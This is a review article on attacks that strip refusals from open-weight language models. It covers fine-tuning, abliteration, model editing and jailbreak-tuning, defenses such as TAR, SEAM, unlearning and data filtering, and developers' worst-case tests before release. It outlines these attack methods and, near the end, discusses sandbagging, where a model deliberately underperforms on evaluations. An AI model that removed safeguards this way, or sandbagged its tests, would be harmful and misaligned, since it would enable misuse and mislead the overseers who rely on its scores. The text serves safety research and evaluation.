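*Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) compared three ways of getting an open-weight model to answer harmful requests: replacing its system prompt, fine-tuning it, and model editing. Model editing changes selected weights so that particular inputs produce new outputs, and developers normally use it to correct outdated facts. The table shows the share of 50 harmful questions that three of the models each answered harmfully.

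| Model | Unchanged | New system prompt | Model editing | Fine-tuning on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 2% | 0% | 65% | 89% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 17% | 55% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 30% | 25% | 74% | 80% |

Fine-tuning was the most effective method on all three models, and the only one that also worked reliably on the three other models in the study. Editing failed on two of those. System prompts mostly had little effect, although one malicious prompt raised Mistral 7B's rate from 64 to 90 percent. One added sentence had a large effect in Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, but the two experiments measure different things. Gong and colleagues asked openly harmful questions, which safety training targets, while Rodríguez Salgado's models had to choose between actions in a workplace story. The models in the comparison are also several years old.

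Attackers do not need a collection of harmful answers either. Gong and colleagues built a second form of fine-tuning that trains a model to process harmful requests the way it processes harmless ones. It uses only the requests and raised the rates of the three models in the table to between 68 and 83 percent.

In 2026, researchers at Microsoft reduced the training data to a single request. The model wrote several answers to it, a second model scored them by how directly and fully they complied, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. This undid the safety behavior of all 15 language models they tried, which had 7 to 20 billion weights. The request was fairly mild and did not mention violence or illegal activity, yet OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b became more compliant in every category of a safety benchmark. The model learned from the scores on many different answers as well as from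 the request itself, but the result still suggests that restricting access to harmful datasets would do little to protect refusals.

### The worst of 360 attempts

Published attacks are hard to compare because each paper uses its own models, data and training settings. A defense may look strong only because the testers chose poor settings for the attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore searched for good settings separately for each model and attack.

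They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion weights against nine attacks. Two of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an honest user might. Three fine-tune it on harmful data, one of them in several languages, and three are forms of the jailbreak-tuning that Murphy and colleagues introduced. The last changes activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. They ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack, or 360 per model.

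Write S(a, t) for the StrongREJECT score after trial t of attack a, K(a, t) for the score on a broad knowledge exam after the same trial, and K₀ for the model's exam score before any attack. The worst case that Hossain and colleagues report is

max S(a, t) over all a and t with K(a, t) ≥ 0.9 K₀.

The condition excludes any trial in which the model lost more than 10 percent of its original exam score. Even with this limit, every model's worst score was above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

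One form of jailbreak-tuning scored highest on 14 of the 21 models, but its average of 0.84 was only slightly above the 0.82 and 0.81 for two ordinary kinds of harmful fine-tuning. The most effective attack varied between models, so thorough testers would still run several. In smaller searches on larger models, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 and Qwen3 32B 0.88, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

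The limit on lost capability matters because a badly damaged model can still get a high StrongREJECT score, as one DeepSeek model did in Murphy and colleagues' tests. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit and looked only for the highest StrongREJECT score, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3 8B's exam score from 59 to 18 percent, far below the minimum of about 53 percent that the limit had set. Such a model would look very dangerous by its StrongREJECT score but might be of little use to a criminal.

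A general knowledge exam is only a rough check on whether a model's harmful advice would work, but its scores tracked other abilities fairly well. When the exam score fell by 10 percent or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least that much in 79 to 89 percent of cases. However, the limit is relative to each model's starting point, which makes a defense that has already damaged the model look better than it is.

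### Training against simulated tampering

One of the best-known defenses, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), rehearses the attack during training. In each round, the software makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on harmful data for several steps. It measures how strongly the attacked copy still prefers refusals to harmful answers, then adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will prefer refusals more. Without a second goal, this could ruin the model, so the software also trains it to keep its predictions and activations on ordinary text. With θ for the weights, the training minimizes

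L(θ) = E[L_refuse(attack(θ))] + λ L_keep(θ),

where E averages over the simulated attacks, L_refuse is high if the attacked copy prefers harmful answers, L_keep is high if the model gets worse at ordinary text, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Another defense, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's usefulness. Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful answers and g_o the gradient for ordinary text. A small step of size η on harmful data changes the weights by −η g_h, and so changes the loss on ordinary text by about

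−η g_h · g_o = −η |g_h| |g_o| cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the gradients. SEAM trains the model so that the two point in opposite directions and cos φ approaches −1. The change is then positive, so each step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. But the formula holds only for small steps near the published weights, and after enough steps the angle may be different.

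Both defenses rely on the attacker resembling the one their designers had in mind. In a review of this research, Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps (weight updates) of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked the defenses, the best ones held for only several hundred steps, and some attacks use many more than that.

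The results from Hossain and colleagues fit this pattern. They tested five published versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that researchers had hardened with different defenses. TAR did best, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on the knowledge exam before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. An attacker needed to preserve only 90 percent of this already low score, and few developers would want to release such a weakened model. A defense called CRL kept the exam score at about 45 percent but lowered the worst score by only 0.01. It helped more against accidents, reducing the average score after fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26.

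Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to each of three models. None held up against all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of them cut the Llama models' exam scores to between 7 and 9 percent without preventing most of the harm. Some defenses worked better against a weakened attack that used fewer steps and only a small share of harmful examples. After careful tuning, one defense lowered Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full attack, the model scored 0.82 or higher with every tuned defense in this experiment. Such a defense might help a company whose customers' data contains a few bad examples, but it wouldn't stop someone trying to remove the model's refusals.

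### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM defend a model against fine-tuning, but much of the knowledge an attacker wants is already in the weights. Kuo and colleagues therefore tried two attacks that require no fine-tuning, abliteration and pre-written openings. They applied both defenses to Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many harmful requests got a harmful answer.

Openings alone had modest effects, while abliteration had much stronger ones. The researchers tried 96 variants of abliteration and counted a request as a success if any variant produced a harmful answer. They also tested the single variant that had worked best on a separate set of requests. The table gives both results for two sets of harmful requests.

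| Requests | Defense | No attack | Best single variant | Any of 96 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 30% | 68% |

The attack defeats SEAM, since one edited copy answers most of the requests. SEAM's training doesn't penalize abliteration, which doesn't follow the gradient for harmful answers.

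The evidence against TAR is weaker. On BeaverTails, the best single variant hardly changed the rate, and counting the best of 96 tries gives the judge 96 chances to mislabel a harmless reply, as with the repeated sampling in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The figures for TAR also vary within the paper. On a third set of requests, HarmBench, one table gives 33 percent for the full search and another gives 77 percent. In a later experiment with a different setup, abliteration succeeded on 83 percent of BeaverTails requests. TAR may have made this attack harder in some runs, but the model again lost a lot of capability, with a knowledge score of 47 percent against 68 percent for the original model.

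Kuo and colleagues propose a fix, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), that also simulates the new attack during training. At each step, ART finds the refusal direction, removes it from a temporary copy of the model, and adjusts the original weights so that harmful answers become less likely even in the copy. It also trains the original model on harmless examples to keep it useful. The next table shows how often two attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B in that later experiment.

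| Defense | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 99% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43% | 67% |

On its own, ART did nothing against fine-tuning, and the combination still failed about half the time or more against each attack. On a 1-billion-weight Gemma model, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 93 to 49 percent but raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 0 to 11 percent. Developers could keep adding attacks to the rehearsal, but attackers can choose their methods after seeing the finished model, and can combine them. Kuo and colleagues conclude that lasting protection will require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

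### Unlearning

Unlearning, in the strict sense, should leave a model indistinguishable from one trained without the unwanted data. Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so most methods modify the finished model instead. They typically lower the probability of text on a dangerous topic or scramble the model's activations when the topic comes up. They also train on ordinary text to protect the model's other abilities.

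*Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and points out that making certain outputs less likely does not guarantee that a model matches a retrained one. The information may remain in the weights, as in the biology experiment by Che and colleagues, where changing the weights or activations restored most of a score that prompts could not restore.

Gong and colleagues saw a similar recovery with DINM, a model-editing method that replaces harmful responses with safe ones. DINM lowered Mistral 7B's rate of harmful answers from 64 to 8 percent. After fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, the rate rose to 82 percent, close to the 89 percent for an untreated copy. Neither of the two unlearning methods they also tested made the models substantially harder to fine-tune for harm. Their experiments used small sets of examples, in one case only 200, so more thorough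 unlearning might last longer.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data instead of trying to remove it from the model later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They first ran a keyword search, which takes little compute, to flag training documents containing terms connected with biological threats. A classifier then checked the flagged documents, and the researchers left out those it labeled dangerous. They compared models trained on the remaining text with a model trained on the full dataset.

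The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted harmful fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as long as the best earlier defenses. This is probably because an attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, whereas removing a refusal only exposes knowledge the model already has.

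The attack takes less computation than its step count suggests. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training a model with 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. A modern data-center chip could do that in less than a day. Collecting 300 million tokens of relevant text is probably harder, and people who know which texts to collect may need the model less. The result also comes from the defense's own developers. Developers of earlier defenses made similar claims, but outside testers defeated those defenses in several hundred steps. TamperBench did not settle whether this result holds, because Hossain and colleagues tested only defenses based on refusal.

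Casper and colleagues estimate that the *Deep Ignorance* filter used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Suppose a collection of a billion documents contains 100,000 dangerous ones. A filter that catches 99 percent of these but also removes 5 percent of the rest would leave 1,000 dangerous documents and discard about 50 million harmless ones. Nobody knows yet whether larger models, which learn more from each document, could pick up the dangerous knowledge from those 1,000. If the filter misses too much, the developer may find out only after a long training run and have to start again.

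Results also differ between kinds of harm. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to give lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It seems less effective against narrow scientific topics and against general tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, so the details of the filter may matter too. A model might also work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents that any sensible filter would keep.

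O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. An auditor who tests only the model on its own would miss this, because a change in the scaffold can supply the missing knowledge. Even with perfect filtering, the protection therefore depends on how hard the documents are to find. It is strongest for knowledge that a model would otherwise have pieced together from many scattered sources, and weakest for anything a user can download and paste into the prompt.

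### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and both need to program well. In October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent.

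The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. They also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which could matter if the hardest tasks are also the most dangerous. But the released model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

This was probably a weaker intervention than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Removing material from post-training would leave whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, and the general training in programming could build on it. The small drop is therefore poor evidence about how well filtering the pretraining data would work for hacking. It does show that a developer can leave attack material out of later training and still produce a model that is much better at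 hacking. The scores also don't show how much harmful fine-tuning it would take to recover the lost 9.5 points.

### Modified models in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to modify one themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, that in July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, describes the resulting model as "an answering machine". The 6,500 figure is for uploads, so it may include many variants of the same few models, and it doesn't show how many people use them or for what. Some users want fiction that the original model won't write, and others are security staff testing their own systems.

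Other uploaders are open about harmful uses. One GLM-5.3 variant's page describes it as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its makers claim to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access or produce malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, grants that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. He still sees a difference between that and offering everyone ready-made copies, which also reach people who lack the skill to make their own.

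In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks, but the uploader kept other modified models on the site. Moonshot had promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4, and by November 11 the same uploader was advertising an unrestricted version.

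## Can a deliberately modified copy stand in for configurations nobody tests?

Moonshot could not test the unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro before someone else made it, and no developer can test every modified copy that other people will make of its model. But a developer can build and test a copy that is more compliant and more skilled than any it expects users to make. If this copy fails at a harmful task, weaker versions should fail too. OpenAI and the startup Thinking Machines Lab both used this reasoning before publishing the weights of their models.

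### What the argument assumes

Write s(c) for the probability that configuration c completes some harmful task, and m for the modified copy. The developer measures s(m), finds it below the threshold p, and concludes that users cannot reach the behavior. The conclusion follows if

s(c) ≤ s(m) for every configuration c within the users' access tier and budget.

Testing m cannot establish this inequality, so the developer has to rely on other assumptions:

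- Nobody else will train or equip the model better than the developer did.
- The copy's score reflects its full ability.
- A copy that fails the test would also fail the real task. Developers can't have a model help build an actual weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work.
- No tool, document or technique that appears later will make another configuration more capable than the copy.

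Which misusers the developer has to outdo depends on how it releases the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort potential misusers into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on published tools to organizations with the resources of an AI developer. They point out that a well-equipped group can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. For an open-weight model, the developer's modified copy therefore has to match what the best-equipped group could make, even if that group is tiny.

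The argument also works only for harms that take skill. A more capable copy would probably give voters an outdated registration deadline less often than the ordinary model, so its good score would be weak evidence that a badly built helpline is safe. And if the copy succeeds at a harmful task, that doesn't show that customers of a closed model could do the same, because they can't remove its refusals or filters.

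### Do tampering attacks predict unknown prompts?

Che and colleagues showed in their biology experiment that prompts can fail to reveal knowledge a model still has. They also examined whether developers could use tampering to anticipate the effects of prompts that nobody has invented yet. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, and saved eight versions from each. Adding one published TAR model gave them 65 models.

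They attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the input. Four of these used software to search for text that raised the model's score, and the fifth used a prompt written by hand. The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two disturbed its activations, one deleted its least important weights, one fine-tuned it on unrelated harmless text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology that the original model and five of the unlearned ones answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25 percent.

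| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

TAR held up best, but the model had trouble writing fluent text. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could undo the other leading methods within roughly 16 steps, though their appendix lists some runs of 25 to 50 steps. However, a single step on harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, and it is very unlikely that the models learned that much biology in one step.

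To see whether different attacks exploit the same weaknesses, the researchers recorded how much each attack raised each model's score. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that together reproduce most of the data. Three patterns explained 89 percent of the variation, so a model's results under a few well-chosen attacks reveal much about its results under the others.

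The success of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers did not closely track that of the input attacks, but it was usually higher. The better of the two did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models, and took far less computation than the automated searches for prompts. Milder forms of tampering, such as deleting weights, were better predictors of how well input attacks would work. When the researchers used four attacks to predict the success of the worst input attack, including tampering among the four modestly raised the correlation between predictions and results, from 0.77 to 0.83.

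AISI then supplied a harder test, its own attack, which most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also attacked nine published versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to succeed more often than input attacks. Three patterns explained 96 percent of the variation, but that is less impressive with only nine models.

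Che and colleagues call the fine-tuning results conservative estimates, meaning that they tend to overstate what prompts can achieve. This pattern appears in their data but is not guaranteed to hold. The worst case for someone who holds the weights is at least as bad as the worst case over prompts alone, but a fine-tuned copy is only one of the configurations that person can reach, and it may reveal less harmful behavior than the best prompt does on the unmodified model. In the table, the best input attack on the original model reached 75 percent, while the best tampering attack reached 71 percent. AISI's attack also beat fine-tuning on the five models noted earlier.

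The 65 models are also weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be, because they all come from one small model and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. Each input attack had to add the same text to every question. Someone who wants the answer to a single question could tailor the prompt to it, and might do better.

The results transferred less well between tests than between attacks. Models' scores on a separate biology test from AISI were only weakly related to how much tampering had raised their scores on the original questions. A developer who finds that the maximum score after tampering is reassuringly low on one biology test therefore can't assume the same for another test, let alone for laboratory work.

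### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, some of its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch.

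The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and scores on general benchmarks held up. For biology, they also trained the model to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. They gave it extra practice finding errors in laboratory protocols, because early experiments had shown that it lagged furthest behind experts on that task. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice exercises with a browser and a command line, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

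The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the modified copy scored above 20 percent, the researchers' rough estimate for experts. On finding errors in protocols, the copy still scored below the expert baseline of 54 percent.

Wallace and colleagues compared the copy with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3. The company had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological capability, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The copy scored one point higher than o3 on an internal test of practical know-how and lower on the other three internal tests. On four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two scored about the same on average.

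Among open-weight models, the modified copy was generally the most capable in biology. But on most tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without a browser. The researchers did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

The hacking training achieved little. The copy's score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75 percent of the professional set. That many tries may be practical when searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

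These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. In biology, the argument that the modified copy's absolute risk is below High rests on two claims, that the copy is no more dangerous than o3 and that o3 is below High. Outsiders cannot easily check the second claim. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2025), which reviewed the methods before release, describes o3 as close to the High threshold and notes that o3 beat the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

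METR's review improved the experiment. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including the extra training on laboratory protocols. But OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology startup that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which would spare a later attacker most of the expense.

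### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of Inkling, a model that handles text, images and audio. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned helpful-only variants of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The variants performed comparably to existing open-weight models. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before release, with FAR.AI covering weapons and hacking, and none found capabilities that meaningfully exceeded those of existing open models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

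This test was narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the variants to comply with harmful requests, whereas Wallace and colleagues also trained theirs to be better at biology and hacking. The Inkling variants can therefore stand in for copies with their refusals removed, but less well for copies trained to be more skilled. Neither the company's post nor its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the variants' scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the comparison was.

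The model card supports the claim that stronger open models were already available. On one benchmark of command-line tasks, Inkling scored 63.8 percent and the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 82.7 percent. But that benchmark measures ordinary technical work, and a model that is weaker overall can still be unusually good at one dangerous task.

### How the hidden risk grows with size

A modified copy is especially informative for large models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger refusals conceal in models of different sizes. They defined

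effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate,

where accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and the compliance rate is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the increase in this product when someone removes the safeguards.

In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on biology rose from about 55 percent for the 1-billion-weight model to about 85 percent for the 405-billion-weight model. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but raised compliance from under 5 percent in most models to as much as 95 percent. If compliance rose from 5 to 95 percent in both the smallest and largest models, the gap between scores with and without safeguards would be about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest. With safeguards in place, most of the models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so an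 auditor who tested only the released versions would have missed the growth in this gap. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights showed a similar pattern.

The gap is better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any one model is. A model with no knowledge of biology would still get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right by chance, which would give it a gap of about 0.23 under the same change in compliance. The measure also assumes that a model that answers harmless test questions correctly will be equally accurate when it helps with an attack. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may overstate the danger.

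How a developer removes the safeguards also matters. Fine-tuning typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with less damage in larger models, while abliteration had little effect on them. A developer who tests only a fine-tuned copy may therefore be testing a damaged model, and would not be able to detect the damage from the multiple-choice scores.

### Reasons the copy may fall short

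Strictly speaking, simulated tampering gives a higher lower bound on what people could extract from the weights, not the "tighter upper bounds" that Tse and colleagues describe, since it shows only what one particular copy can do. The developer's tampering has to outdo everyone else's best attempt, and Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also list methods that researchers have not yet seriously tested against tamper-resistant models, including merging models and training one model on another's outputs. Nobody knows which mix of methods comes closest to the worst case.

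OpenAI had advantages that few attackers have, including its own training software and staff who had built the model, but Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was small and lacked, among other things, examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolds, although other researchers had improved results by having a model delegate parts of a task. They also did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

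No test in 2025 could have included tools that did not exist yet. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures in hacking to general problems, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and giving up too soon. A better scaffold might fix some of these without changing the weights. Search tools can also supply knowledge that a model lacks, but a model that knows little biology may be worse at searching for it, since human experts find answers online more effectively than novices do. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

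Newer models can also help improve older ones. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in Inkling's final training phase. An attacker could do the same for an old model, although someone with a better open model would usually use that one instead. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes materially. Once the weights are published, though, a developer can do little about a bad result except warn people.

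A model may also underperform on purpose, a behavior called sandbagging. Researchers have built password-locked models that imitate this behavior. Removing refusals doesn't solve the problem, because a model can comply with a request and still give a deliberately poor answer. Fine-tuning on correct answers may help, since it makes those answers more likely whatever the model would otherwise have done. Reinforcement learning, the main method that Wallace and colleagues used, is less dependable here because it can reward only the good attempts a model makes, and a sandbagging model may make none.

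Wallace and colleagues attribute gpt-oss's failures in hacking to lack of skill, which is the simpler explanation. But a sandbagging model might also give up early and guess, so low scores can't rule out sandbagging. An auditor would need other evidence, such as a sudden jump in scores after a little training on correct answers.

### Added risk and total risk

Both companies based their arguments partly on marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Absolute risk is the total. Suppose existing open models create a 1 percent chance per year of some disaster, and publishing a new one would raise it to 1.1 percent. The marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points and the absolute risk is 1.1 percent.

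A developer can defend basing its decision on the marginal figure, because the other models remain available and the chance stays at 1 percent even if it keeps the new model private. Refusing to publish would reduce the chance by only 0.1 points and give up the benefits of an open model, such as independent research and private use on people's own computers. If the new model does no more than existing ones, keeping it private doesn't reduce the risk at all.

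But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each add 0.1 percentage points would double the risk in the example to 2 percent, even though each looked acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning about successive releases. Wallace and colleagues give it about their own method and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Their study considered absolute risk, though imperfectly, by comparing gpt-oss with o3 and the High level as well as with other open models.

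Thinking Machines put more weight on the comparison with models people could already download. It acknowledges that staying behind the most dangerous open models is "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether features such as easy customization would make harmful abilities easier to use. But its 2026 baseline models were newer than those OpenAI had used a year earlier. A model could pass the 2026 comparison with abilities that would have stood out in 2025, and neither comparison would measure how much the total risk had grown in between.

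A model can also pose little marginal risk and still be highly capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that on OpenAI's test of practical biological know-how, the best open and closed models all came within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts. Small differences between those models are little help in deciding whether any of them should be freely available.

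A fixed ceiling on total risk would stop the steady rise, but it would favor earlier releases. If the ceiling in the example were 1.5 percent, the first five releases would pass and the sixth would fail, although it adds no more risk than the others. Developers would then have a reason to publish early, before competitors used up the allowance. Total risk also depends on society's defenses, such as software security and checks on DNA orders, and Tse and colleagues argue that the acceptable level of capability should depend on them too. If those defenses improve as fast as the models do, successive releases need not raise the total. Estimating total risk is much harder than comparing two test scores, which helps explain why developers prefer the comparison.

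### Releasing in stages

A developer that is unsure about its modified copy can widen access gradually and watch what people do. It might begin with a few vetted testers using an API, then open the API to the public with monitoring, then offer fine-tuning, and publish the weights last. Until then, it can still change the safeguards or stop.

Real users can supply evidence that a developer's own copy can't, because they have tools, data and purposes that the developer did not think of. Fine-tuning access is particularly useful for gathering this evidence. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer offering it as a step toward open weights would usually not want to restrict the training data, since the aim is to see realistic misuse while the developer can still monitor it. Early access also gives defenders time to prepare. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which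 selected organizations could use for this purpose before the public had access.

Some technical methods would allow more levels of access between an API and open weights. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody else could run the whole model without the developer. Casper and colleagues caution that attackers might reconstruct the missing layers, and that sending data back and forth slows the model down. Encrypted models that need the developer's help to process each request are so far practical only with tens of millions of weights, far too few for a leading language model.

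Monitored use probably understates later misuse. If the developer has announced that it will release the weights, someone planning a serious crime has good reason to wait for them, so a trial period with little observed misuse is weak evidence about the most dangerous users. It is better evidence about accidents and careless misuse, which people don't try to hide.

The developer of GLM-5.3 released it in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the developer, vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access and an API followed, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The staging may have given defenders useful time, but it did not prevent people from later publishing versions of GLM-5.3 built for cyberattacks.

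A staged release works as a test only if the results can change the release decision. When Thinking Machines released Inkling on July 15, 2026, it previewed Inkling-Small and said it would release the weights after testing. It released them on July 30, according to the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). The company has not yet said what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should halt the process, but it plans to publish stop conditions for future models.

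## What can a finite set of tests prove?

A developer can run only a limited number of tests on any copy of a model before release. Even if no test finds a failure, the true failure rate may be above zero. Statistics can put an upper bound on that rate, but the usual bounds apply only to the configuration tested and to requests like those tested.

### A thousand clean tests

Suppose an auditor sends a model n requests, drawn independently and at random from some large pool, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The auditor can rule out every p that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent. The largest p that remains satisfies

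(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a product used ten million times could fail about 30,000 times. To lower the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses, the auditor would need about 30 million clean tests.

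The 95 percent confidence means that if auditors applied the method to many models, the bound would be too low for at most one in 20. An auditor who applies the method to many configurations of one model needs a stricter threshold, because some could pass by luck.

The bound also covers only what the auditor sampled. A thousand correct answers from a voting app with web search on give no bound for the same app with search off, and a thousand questions in English give none for Spanish. Even small changes in wording can affect how often a model answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways that weren't meant to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Microsoft's open-weight model Phi-4 would answer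 the original wording harmfully about once in a million tries, and the worst rewording 19 percent of the time.

### When the model has seen the test

Random sampling isn't enough if the developer has trained the model on the test questions. In the extreme case, a model could learn the right answers to all 1,000 questions and fail on everything else. The auditor would then calculate an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the failure rate, when the true rate is close to 100 percent.

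*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) examines what an auditor can conclude when the test may have been part of the training data. It proves that an auditor who sees just the model's answers to the test can reliably measure its performance only if a fairly small number of distinct inputs make up most of what users ask. In that case, the test includes most of those inputs, so a model that memorized the right answers will also give them to users. For example, many users of a transit agency's chatbot will ask what a monthly pass costs, so it makes sense to test that question even if it appears many times in the training data.

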